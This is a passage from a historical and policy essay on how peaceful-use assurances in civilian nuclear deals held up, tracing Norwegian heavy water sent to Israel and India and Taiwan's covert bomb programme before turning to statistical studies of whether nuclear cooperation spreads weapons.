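Norway and Israel exchanged documents on 25 February 1959. Israel promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes and accepted that Norway could verify this. The IAEA could take over the checking later if both sides agreed. That June, Olaf Solli, the Norwegian official in charge of atomic matters, told a visiting American that Norway could end the agreement and the sale if Israel broke the safeguards article (US Atomic Energy Commission, *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry*, 1959). Milhollin says the agreement also let Norway take the water back if Israel refused inspection. Forland points out that these terms were stricter than any international rule of the time, because the IAEA's statute did not clearly require safeguards on heavy water.

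Norway's right to inspect may have had a serious gap. Forland, drawing on the Norwegian writer Odd Karsten Tveit, reports that Israel would not let Norwegians check the water inside the plant, and that Norway settled for confirming that it existed outside the reactor. Heavy water helps to make plutonium only while it is in a reactor, so an inspector limited in this way could not verify peaceful use. Milhollin, citing the Norwegian Foreign Ministry, writes in Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) that Norway could inspect any facility that used the water. In October 1987 a ministry spokesman claimed a right to inspect Dimona itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Both accounts could be true if the signed text gave Norway broader rights than the negotiators had privately agreed.

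The water came from Britain because Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian producer, feared that selling directly to Israel would cost it fertiliser business in Egypt. Noratom bought back 20 tonnes that Britain had purchased from Norway and no longer needed, and the water went to Israel in two loads from a British port, according to Dawn's *How Britain gave Israel the nuclear bomb*. Solli said this also meant that Noratom did not need a Norwegian export licence. Milhollin wrote that Israel's supporters pushed a licence through the Foreign Ministry, but Solli was speaking within months of the sale and is probably the better source.

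Britain did not ask Israel for a separate promise of peaceful use. "It would be somewhat overzealous for us to insist on safeguards," a civil servant wrote, in papers quoted by The Washington Times (2005). Because Norway was formally the seller, British officials could leave the controls to Oslo, which made Norway responsible for a shipment that never passed through its ports.

Solli did not tell the American how much water Norway had sold, and he asked for strict confidence. The memorandum then got lost among middle-ranking officials in Washington, and their superiors did not see it until December 1960. Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had discovered Dimona a year or two earlier, it might have stopped the project at the start by putting pressure on France and Norway.

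### One inspection

Norway made its only inspection during a private visit to Israel by Jens Christian Hauge, a former defence minister, who took two samples of heavy water and found nothing suspicious. Freytag and Milhollin date the visit to 1961 and Forland to 1962. Dimona did not start until 1963, so on either date the water could not yet have been used to make plutonium. According to Milhollin's chronology, the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's A-Bombs and Norway's Heavy Water*, it was stored unused in drums. Hauge had probably also helped to found Noratom, the company that sold the water, since Milhollin mentions a former defence minister among its founders.

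Norwegians did not return to inspect the heavy water once the reactor was running. In 1970 Norway sold Israel another tonne on the same terms, a natural opportunity to ask about the first twenty. Ignorance does not explain the lapse, because Randers, who had negotiated the first sale, knew as much about inspection as almost anyone. From 1960 he chaired the working group that drafted the IAEA's safeguards rules.

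It is hard to say whether regular Norwegian visits would have kept the plutonium out of bombs. American specialists inspected Dimona every year from 1965 to 1969, and in 1968 the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel had already made a bomb. Norwegian inspectors might have seen no more than the Americans did. But Norway also had a contractual claim to the water, which Israel would have struggled to replace in the 1960s. If Norway had demanded access, Israel would have had to account for the plutonium or openly break its word, and losing the water could have stopped the reactor.

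### Exposure and refusal

On 5 October 1986 the London *Sunday Times* published an account by Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, of an underground plant there that extracted plutonium for bombs. That month Norway released the terms of the 1959 sale. In November Milhollin's organisation published a study showing that Dimona was running on Norwegian heavy water. In the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, Milhollin later credited this study with revealing Norway's right to inspect, but his own 1987 article says that the Norwegian government had released the details first.

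The Norwegian Foreign Ministry at first said that, as far as it knew, Israel was using the water peacefully. After press articles and questions in parliament, it asked Israel informally in early 1987 to admit the IAEA. Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, who had negotiated the Dimona deal with France thirty years earlier, answered Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland that April. According to JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the IAEA the Use It* (1987), he said that Israel had received several deliveries of heavy water, so it was technically "impossible" to trace any one of them, and that the IAEA was not objective.

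The complaint about bias was weak, because the IAEA was already inspecting American heavy water in Israel. JTA's *Norway Mulls Probe of How Its Heavy Water Was Used by Israel* reports that Norway nonetheless did not treat Israel's answer as a clear refusal. Norway made a formal demand on 30 September 1987, and Israel formally refused. Norway then announced that it would do its own inspection and sent a technical team in October, but Israel did not let the team inspect anything.

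### Whose water was in the reactor?

Israel's other argument, that it had mixed the stocks, deserves more attention because nobody can separate two suppliers' heavy water once it is in the same tank. Besides the Norwegian water, Israel had imported 3.9 tonnes from the United States in 1963, also under a promise of peaceful use. According to Milhollin's article *A Heavy Water Whitewash* (Arbeiderbladet, 1988), Israel told Norway during the talks that the 20 tonnes from Norway had been only half of what the reactor needed.

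Suppose, then, that Dimona held 40 tonnes, 20 of them Norwegian, and made 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is Milhollin's estimate for the reactor at its original power and enough for two bombs. The amount that Norway could claim depends on the rule:

- If Norway must identify its own water, it can claim nothing.
- If plutonium is divided in proportion to the water, Norway can restrict 4 kilograms a year to peaceful use.
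- If any controlled water brings the whole output under inspection, Norway can ask to see all 8 kilograms.

Milhollin argued for the proportional rule, which resembles the IAEA's practice of counting equal quantities. In *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (Aftenposten, 1988), he reported that the United States and the IAEA applied the strictest rule to even the slightest amount of controlled water. Israel said it had never used the American water, and this rule gave it a strong reason to say so. In the example, 3.9 tonnes would account for less than 0.8 kilograms of the reactor's output a year under the proportional rule, but would subject the entire output to controls under the strictest rule.

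Outsiders could not easily check that statement either. Heavy water that has been in a reactor contains about a thousand times more tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, than unused heavy water. A tritium test shows whether heavy water has been used, but not which country supplied it. Israel could have put the American heavy water into Dimona, shown inspectors the same amount of unused heavy water from elsewhere, and passed the test. According to Milhollin, the IAEA did not test for tritium, and it hardly inspected heavy water at all before the late 1970s.

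Mixing stocks defeats a promise completely only if some of the stock came without conditions. When Dimona started, the United States and Norway were the only main exporters, and both had attached conditions to what they sold Israel. The French author Pierre Péan claims that France secretly flew in a few more tonnes in 1960, though American and Norwegian records show no such transfer. France had promised both suppliers not to re-export their water without permission, so Israel would have had no unrestricted right to that water either. Israel's argument became stronger when it later built its own heavy-water plant, because under the proportional rule every tonne it made reduced Norway's share.

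### The buy-back

In April 1988 Israel offered a compromise that would let Norwegians inspect about nine tonnes of heavy water away from the reactor, with no guarantee that it was Norwegian. Israel would not show them any plutonium, and said the other twelve tonnes of heavy water had been lost in operation. Milhollin called the offer a whitewash. But if Forland is right about the 1959 negotiations, Israel was offering roughly what it had agreed to then, which was to let Norwegians see heavy water outside the reactor.

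The claimed losses are hard to believe. Milhollin puts normal losses for such a reactor at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, which would have left between 16 and 18.5 of the 21 tonnes after 25 years. To end up with nine, Israel would have had to lose more than 3 per cent of the remaining water every year. Freytag reports that a Norwegian nuclear scientist confirmed at the time that losses on this scale could occur. But when Israel finally sold water back, it said 10.5 tonnes remained, so the figure of nine was probably not a careful measurement.

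Diplomats initialled the compromise on 9 June 1988. Kåre Willoch, a former prime minister who chaired the parliament's foreign relations committee, then announced that he could not support it, and the government dropped it. The United States said it backed Norway "in principle" but stayed out of the dispute. In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tonnes of heavy water. The sale, which Freytag dates to 1991, ended Norway's right to inspect. Norway never learned what had happened to the plutonium. The journalists Leer-Salvesen and Eraker later found the last of the returned water in barrels at Norway's Halden research reactor, which used a little of it each year.

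Israel almost certainly broke its promise, based on evidence from Vanunu, the CIA and French officials. Like India, it described its work as peaceful. Cohen and Burr report that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament in December 1960 that Dimona was "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and privately gave the United States the same assurance. But India set off its device openly and called the explosion itself peaceful, while Israel kept its weapons work secret. Secrecy was enough as long as Norway did not ask.

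### Two resales to India

While Norway was pursuing Israel, it discovered that it had lost track of two other shipments. In 1983 the West German company Rohstoff-Einfuhr, owned by a trader named Alfred Hempel, ordered 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, though it normally bought one or two tonnes a year. *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (Milhollin, 1988) reports that the company promised to use the water for "peaceful research projects" and not to re-export it to any country outside the NPT. The West German government certified that the water would not go elsewhere without official consent, and Norway licensed the shipment for Frankfurt. While the loaded plane was at Oslo airport, the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel. The plane took on Soviet heavy water there and left the same day for Bombay.

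Hempel's company had named a state research institute at Jülich as the destination. The institute had no use for 15 tonnes of heavy water, and Norway could have learned this by asking. The Norwegian Foreign Ministry did not confirm the diversion until 1988, according to TIME's *A Case of Hot Water*.

The other shipment was 12.5 tonnes that Romania bought in 1986 after promising not to re-export it without permission. IAEA inspectors worked in Romania, but they tracked plutonium, not heavy water, so the water could leave unnoticed. Milhollin at first suspected that it had gone to Israel. Official Romanian records later showed that it went to India, according to *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* in The Risk Report, which is published by Milhollin's own organisation.

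India had good reason to buy heavy water in secret. Its first reactor at Madras was not covered by any peaceful-use promise, but it stood idle for almost two years for lack of heavy water, and buying it openly would have brought inspectors. India denied any secret purchases. Down To Earth's *Absurd charge* reports that P. K. Iyengar, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, said a country that made and exported heavy water did not need Norway's. But India's own auditor had calculated that the country made about 190 tonnes between 1978 and 1986, while its four uninspected reactors needed 600 tonnes.

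Norway could do little about either shipment, because the promises it held came from a German trader and the Romanian government. India had promised Norway nothing and had not joined the NPT. Norway therefore depended on the governments in between, and West Germany declined to investigate, saying the water had never entered its territory. Milhollin argues that West Germany was responsible because its certificate had secured the export. That is a fair reading of the certificate, but Norway could not make West Germany accept it. In 1992 Norway announced that it could not legally compel India to return the water. By then a law had ended Norway's heavy water exports, except for tiny amounts for research (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1989).

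## Taiwan's research reactor and the weapons programme the United States stopped

Taiwan promised several times to keep its nuclear work peaceful, and each time some part of its government continued towards a bomb. The programme relied on a Canadian reactor of the same model as CIRUS, though Taiwan's was under IAEA safeguards. Taiwan never built a weapon. The United States, which had not sold the reactor, repeatedly discovered the weapons work and in 1988 made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

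### A reactor without a reprocessing plant

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, fifteen years after Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the mainland and withdrew to Taiwan. Mike Weber, a former State Department employee, says in Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* that the test badly shook Chiang, who told American officials that a single attack could wipe out the island and doubted that American protection would prevent one. The defence ministry's Chungshan Institute soon drew up a plan to buy a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make heavy water and another to separate plutonium.

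Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, argued against the plan in 1967. *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (Wu, 1988) reprints his advice. He said that Taiwan had too little money and too few trained people, and that a plutonium plant would make other governments suspect a weapons programme. He proposed buying only the reactor, accepting the IAEA's terms and putting a civilian committee in charge. Chiang agreed, though people at Chungshan later called Wu a national traitor.

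In 1969 the government ordered a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada for its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. The reactor started up in April 1973. According to FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*, the institute lay inside the same security perimeter as Chungshan. Wu had stopped the openly military version of the plan, but the government still went ahead with the reactor, which was the part that made plutonium. In 1988 Wu regretted that the advice had not affected what followed.

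While Taiwan was negotiating for a German reactor in 1967, the US embassy in Taipei wanted to block the sale. The State Department replied that possible weapons research was irrelevant as long as the contract included IAEA safeguards, as Burr (1999) shows in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*. By 1973 that view was harder to hold, because the embassy had heard that Taiwan treated its Canadian reactor as a military secret under an admiral's direct control, and that the reactor had no research programme. The IAEA also had to inspect discreetly, because it had come under pressure to end its contacts with Taiwan after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971.

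The CIA estimated in 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, and State Department scientists later estimated one. To use the plutonium in weapons, Taiwan would first have to extract it from the fuel, and it still lacked a reprocessing plant. Safeguards allowed reprocessing as long as inspectors could watch.

So Washington tried to keep Taiwan from buying a plant. It refused to sell one in 1969, and in early 1973 it pressed West Germany until the firm Uhde backed out of a deal. Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, then told the American ambassador that Taiwan had decided not to buy. By October Taiwan was talking to French and Belgian companies. American experts visited in November and warned that Taiwan was putting nuclear cooperation at risk, and Shen assured them that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea, according to Burr's collection, *U.S.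 Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007).

### Confrontations in 1976, 1977 and 1978

In the summer of 1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again trying to buy a reprocessing plant, and the head of IAEA safeguards also had suspicions after an inspection. Ambassador Leonard Unger delivered a formal protest in September. According to Weber, the United States also threatened damage to the wider relationship, including security. Taiwan replied in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier, repeated the promise to Unger in person, and his cabinet announced it publicly. Chiang also offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger worried that this would imply dissatisfaction with the IAEA's inspectors, and suggested regular visits by expert teams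 instead.

About four months later, the State Department learned that the research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. An American team went to Taiwan in January 1977 and told the institute's leaders about Washington's stricter attitude. The leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". At about the same time, an inspector, probably from the IAEA, discovered that the reactor's spent-fuel pond had an exit that safeguards did not cover. Someone could have taken fuel out through it, although nobody found any missing.

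In March Washington therefore went beyond seeking a promise about reprocessing. It demanded that Taiwan bring every present and future nuclear facility under its cooperation agreement with the United States, end all work leading to weapons-usable material and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan also had to stop operating the reactor until the two governments agreed on a research programme and on what to do with the spent fuel, and avoid any activity that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Burr (2007) notes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that the State Department even drafted Taiwan's reply. Chiang accepted the basic demands in April. The institute closed its "hot laboratory", which could separate small amounts of plutonium, and told most of its officials that the reactor was off for routine maintenance.

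The reactor restarted in 1978. That summer an American team visited Chungshan against its director's wishes and saw signs of secret research on enriching uranium. Unger took a new protest to Chiang, who was now president, and had never seen him so angry. Chiang complained that Washington dealt with Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week he gave his broadest promise so far. He wrote that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device".

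American officials disagreed about how far to trust this. The State Department's intelligence staff found it highly reassuring and saw no evidence of a weapons programme, but the embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping open the option of building weapons, according to the National Security Archive. In January 1979, as the United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others there disagreed.

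### Weapons on demand

Removing the spent fuel would have done more than any other American demand to prevent a bomb, because it would have left nothing to reprocess. It was also the slowest to carry out. The two governments did not agree to ship all of it to the United States until June 1982. In March 1986 about 2,000 rods were still in storage, according to a State Department memorandum, Negroponte's *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (1986). The reactor was discharging 180 more each year. Removing all the fuel would cost about $100 million, and the governments had not agreed who would pay for most of it.

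At 180 rods a year, that stock was about eleven years of operation. By the American estimates of one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year, it would have held enough for ten to twenty bombs. That is probably too high, because the lower estimate assumed the reactor ran at full capacity, but even half as much would have been a serious stock. The memorandum nonetheless called the safeguards adequate.

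The year before, General Hau Pei-tsun had ordered the research institute to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. Taiwan's military chose that period because it thought it could hold out no longer against a Chinese attack.

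The plan was to prepare everything needed for a weapon but not build one until ordered to. Scientists simulated explosions on computers and tested high explosives. They ruled out a full nuclear test because the island was too small and a test at sea would cause too much political trouble. The weapon was to go inside a fighter jet's spare fuel tank, according to Lo and Chung in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*.

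Taiwan had no bomb and had not decided to build one, so it could almost defend its statement that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. Its promise not to separate plutonium through reprocessing was harder to get around, because the plan required separated plutonium. In the 1980s, Taiwan secretly began building a new plant to produce it.

### Chang Hsien-yi

The US government learned of the new plant mainly from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director. Taiwan's military had sent him to study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and after his return in 1977 he led the work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He told Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, that he began talking to the CIA in 1980 and became an informant in 1984. Lo and Chung date the CIA's approach to 1982. Every few months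 Chang met a case officer in a Taipei safe house to confirm intelligence and describe recent projects. He also photographed documents.

Chang has given more than one reason. At the launch of a book of interviews, he said he feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons" (Taipei Times, 2017). He also took seriously China's warning that it would respond with force to a Taiwanese bomb, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened his view.

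In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, explains that Chang's information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have identified him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. The Institute for Science and International Security says the Reagan administration had feared that when Chiang died, General Hau might seize power and order nuclear weapons built.

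American officials then went to the research institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. The new president, Lee Teng-hui, gave Reagan written guarantees. Fifty lorries filled the unfinished plutonium plant with concrete to make it unusable, taking most of the island's production for the day. The reactor had stopped by late March, the Los Angeles Times reported, while Taiwan still denied that it had ever planned to make weapons. Taiwan sent its heavy water to the United States, along with almost all the spent fuel over the next few years. Thirty-nine rods were still at the institute in 2014, according to the Taipei Times (2014).

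### How close Taiwan came

Farley writes that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a device within a few months, too quickly for Beijing or Washington to stop it. David Ho, who ran the research institute's computing laboratory, describes a project that came close to completion, according to Thinking Taiwan's *核彈MIT*, a review of his memoir. The review also says that Taiwan had no aircraft or missile able to carry the weapon. Ho came to fear that the bombs would be set off in Taiwan itself to deter an invasion.

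Burr's account makes the programme look less advanced. When the Americans found the hot cell, Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Three to six months was General Hau's target, and Taiwan had probably not reached it, because the plant meant to supply the plutonium was unfinished. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, since the design and simulation work seems to have been well advanced while the supply of bomb material was not.

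The earlier history of plutonium separation is also unclear. In 2004 the Associated Press reported that IAEA samples suggested Taiwan had carried out separation experiments until the mid-1980s. Taiwanese officials told the Taipei Times (2004) that the report was misleading, and that the experiments dated from decades earlier and concerned fuel for power stations.

Much of the technical detail comes from people with reasons to tell the story as they do. Chang has to justify leaving, Ho became an anti-nuclear activist, and Albright and Stricker present the case as a success with lessons for Iran and North Korea. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave Albright and Stricker's book two stars out of five and thought it neglected many of the most important questions.

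### What stopped the programme

American pressure was strong because Taiwan depended on the United States. If Taiwan had refused, it would have risked losing its closest ally, its arms imports and the enriched uranium for its nuclear power stations, which had six reactors by the mid-1980s. An American fuel embargo would have affected only the power stations, because the research reactor, like CIRUS, did not need enriched uranium. Canada had built the research reactor but had nothing comparable to withhold. Taiwan's dependence on American protection did not come from the peaceful-use assurance. Its fuel supply was partly connected to the assurance, because from 1978 a breach could end American nuclear exports.

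The assurances did lead to inspections. The IAEA was at the reactor because Canada's sale required safeguards, and the American teams came under understandings that Washington extracted from 1976 onwards. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997) credits the IAEA with a vital part in uncovering the secret work of the 1970s. The agency then put more cameras at the reactor and checked the irradiated fuel. Inspections were less effective in the 1980s. An official could call the safeguards adequate while Taiwan's nuclear research institute was working to General Hau's order, because safeguards tracked the fuel and revealed little about computer codes, explosives tests or an undeclared plant.

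Informants revealed much of what inspectors could not see, independently of the contracts. Chang was the most important, but there were others. In 1966 a history professor with good contacts told the US embassy that Chiang Kai-shek was behind the weapons effort, and in 1972 a West German diplomat disclosed the reprocessing deal. Albright and Stricker conclude that Chang was not spying in the 1970s, so the CIA probably had another source then. Informants can report on plans as well as material, but a supplier cannot require them in an agreement, and Washington could use Chang's evidence openly only once he was safely out of the country.

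Dissent among Taiwan's own scientists mattered twice. Wu helped to defeat the 1967 plan, though its supporters got their reactor two years later. Chang's doubts were decisive because they led him to the CIA. Internal argument had not been enough to stop a military programme under an autocratic government.

Burr argues in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that protests to Chiang would have been less effective without Taiwan's unusual relationship with the United States. One could go further and argue that the alliance alone made the protests effective and the pledge was only a pretext. American motives fit this reading. Washington worried about Taiwan's programme largely because a Taiwanese bomb would have upset its opening to Beijing, and it was much more tolerant of Israel. A 2019 opinion article in the Taipei Times complains of this difference in treatment.

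This objection seems right about why Taiwan gave way, but it does not explain what Taiwan conceded. Under safeguards alone, Taiwan could have reprocessed fuel with inspectors present and called a plutonium plant part of its power programme, as it often did. After 1976, building such a plant was a breach whatever its stated purpose. The United States could therefore demand that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell before the cell had produced any plutonium, without proving that anyone had decided to make a bomb. Taiwan exploited ambiguities in the 1977 agreement, but the agreement let Washington object earlier, years before a weapon existed.

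Taiwan's dependence on American protection was part of why it wanted a bomb, and it also left Taiwan vulnerable to pressure to give the programme up. Weber points out that the programme intensified as that protection weakened, with troops leaving in the 1970s and the defence treaty ending in 1980. Some in Taiwan still think it gave up too much. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, calls Chang a traitor, arguing that the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Albright thinks they would have made a Chinese attack more likely. Farley accepts that American concern about proliferation was genuine, but observes that ending the programme also kept Taiwan reliant on Washington for its security, which by 2019 looked "just a trifle tenuous".

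## The record of civilian nuclear cooperation as a whole

India, Israel and Taiwan are well-known cases because each used technology from a peaceful deal in a weapons effort. Few people write about the research reactors in Denmark or Peru because nothing similar happened there. The well-known cases show how a peaceful-use assurance can fail, but not how often. To find the wider pattern, several political scientists have recorded year by year which of the world's countries received nuclear help and which then sought nuclear weapons.

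Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who makes grants in nuclear security, counts nine nuclear-armed countries today. He thinks forecasters of the time went wrong by treating technology as the main barrier, when most states that could have built a bomb weighed the drawbacks and chose not to. Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear help made states more likely to build one.

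### Seeking a bomb and breaking a promise

These scholars measured whether a state sought nuclear weapons and whether it acquired them. They did not measure whether it broke a promise to a supplier. A state can seek weapons without breaking such a promise, or break one without seeking weapons.

Nicholas Miller's 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* lists 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued weapons. Romania is on the list because it considered a bomb but took no major step towards one. Yet it resold Norwegian heavy water to India after promising not to, and Robichaud notes that the IAEA discovered in the 1990s that Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

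China built a bomb after receiving Soviet help, but it can hardly have betrayed a supplier that wanted it better armed. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union gave it key parts for plants to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. According to Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Moscow did so partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted China better able to deter one. Taiwan, by contrast, broke several promises and never had a weapon, so it counts as a state that tried and failed.

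So recipients may not have diverted what they received even if civilian help does make weapons more likely, and the suppliers' contracts may not have worked even if the help makes no difference.

### Two thousand agreements

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) made the broadest case against civilian help. He analysed more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers tend to consider innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann wrote that states are "much more likely"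 to want and build weapons as help accumulates, particularly if an international crisis follows.

It makes sense that threats matter, because reactors and trained staff make a bomb easier to build, but a government that feels safe still has little reason to build one. India had its reactor before China had the bomb.

One difficulty is that Fuhrmann counted agreements, and governments sign many that come to little. The data draw on a list that James Keeley of the University of Calgary still maintains. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) records each agreement's parties, title or subject, and dates. A simple count gives an exchange of students the same weight as a reactor. Fuhrmann did separate the agreements by type, and found that those on nuclear power were associated with a higher chance that a country would seek weapons. But Miller points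 out that 24 countries in the data signed nuclear power agreements and never began to build a power reactor.

Five of those 24 (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) also appear on Miller's list of states that sought weapons. For them, the statistics may link a weapons programme to power stations that never existed. The cooperation could still have mattered, since France supplied Iraq's Osirak research reactor, but then a researcher should count the reactor rather than the signature.

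Civilian nuclear help and weapons programmes may also have a common cause, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian technology. Taiwan's defence ministry drew up its weapons plan before the country had a large reactor, and Miller finds that France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors only after their weapons programmes had started.

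Suppliers also choose whom to help. In another article Fuhrmann found that states give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A country with a dangerous neighbour is therefore more likely to receive help, and also more likely to want a bomb whether or not anyone helps it. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries and alliances, but not for a cabinet's private intentions.

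### Reprocessing plants and bomb designs

Kroenig looked only at what he calls sensitive assistance, which means helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary research and power reactors do not qualify, so his data do not count CIRUS or Taiwan's Canadian reactor as sensitive assistance.

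By this definition, 12 countries received sensitive help between 1945 and 2000. Nine countries acquired weapons in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the 12. Kroenig compared 156 countries, adjusting for wealth, industry, rivals, allies, type of government and trade. He found that sensitive help raised the risk of acquiring a bomb about eightfold (by 711 per cent), and that a substantial steel and electricity industry raised it about thirtyfold.

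To address the problem of intentions, Kroenig repeated the analysis on only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, where the increase fell to 338 per cent. He also paired observations of recipients with those of similar countries that had received nothing, and found an increase of more than 1,200 per cent. This pairing makes the countries alike only in the traits recorded in the data. Even among governments with weapons programmes, the most determined probably searched hardest for a reprocessing plant, as Taiwan did in West Germany, France and Belgium.

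The three successes, though, are poor evidence about whether peaceful-use promises hold. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a weapon design. These suppliers knew they were helping to make a bomb, so a peaceful-use clause would have been irrelevant. Japan's purchase of reprocessing technology from France in 1971 was closer to an ordinary sale, and Japan has no nuclear weapons. Kroenig's eightfold risk therefore mainly measures the effect of deliberate help. A supplier that wants its customer to stay peaceful can use it to identify dangerous items, but not to judge how far to trust the customer's word.

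*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, *International Security*, and Fuhrmann joined the exchange. The difference between the two original articles matters for suppliers. If only sensitive help is dangerous, a supplier can sell reactors and refuse reprocessing plants, which was American policy towards Taiwan. If Fuhrmann is right, even selling reactors alone carries a risk, and no help is "proliferation-proof".

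India gives Fuhrmann some support, because the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor that Kroenig's definition of sensitive help excludes. But India also needed its reprocessing plant, which foreign companies had reportedly supplied. Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive help. If he did, four of 13 recipients would have built bombs, instead of three of 12.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, studied help from the IAEA itself. Miller cites it as finding that proliferation was more likely among states that received the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle, which covers making, using and reprocessing reactor fuel. This is awkward for an agency whose job is to prevent military use. The aid may have given governments useful skills, or governments considering a bomb may have asked for it. Both could be true, and they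 would be hard to tell apart in the data.

### Few bombs, many explanations

All of these results rest on so few events that one doubtful case can change a finding. By the coding that Miller uses, only about 15 weapons programmes began between 1954 and 2000, and scholars have proposed more than thirty factors that supposedly predict them.

Iran is such a case. Construction of its power reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 and stopped during the Iran–Iraq war, when Iran's weapons programme began. If Iran counts as having had an energy programme at the time, Miller's simplest model suggests that a power reactor, running or under construction, multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven if reactors made no difference. Without Iran, the odds multiply by about 2.1, and chance would produce the gap about one time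 in four.

Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and that in some of them civilian help was associated with a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek did not believe the help had caused this and suspected a factor missing from the data. Alexander Montgomery found something similar and was more willing to believe it. Bleek's suspicion seems reasonable, but a missing factor could also have made help look dangerous in the studies with positive findings.

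The statistics also cannot show whether Atoms for Peace as a whole spread or slowed the bomb. The researchers compared countries with one another, mostly over years when the IAEA and its safeguards already existed. Nobody can observe how many bombs there would be if Washington had kept to its 1946 policy of secrecy. The Arms Control Association credits Eisenhower's programme with creating much of the IAEA safeguards system, which it says helped to detect and defeat diversion in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. But it also notes that India, Israel and Pakistan diverted American help, and it holds the United States responsible for stirring up interest in nuclear technology in Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, which had no earlier programme.

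### Why a power station may hold a country back

Miller studied nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors for electricity that were running or under construction. He accepts that such a programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also creates two political obstacles.

A civilian nuclear programme attracts outside attention. A country that builds power reactors buys from foreign firms, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has inspectors at its plants. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import reprocessing or enrichment technology, which they said they needed for their energy programmes. In all five cases the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the exports or tightening the safeguards.

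States that avoided building power stations could be harder to catch. After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Iraq worked on enrichment largely unseen. In a 1983 report, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and assumed that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

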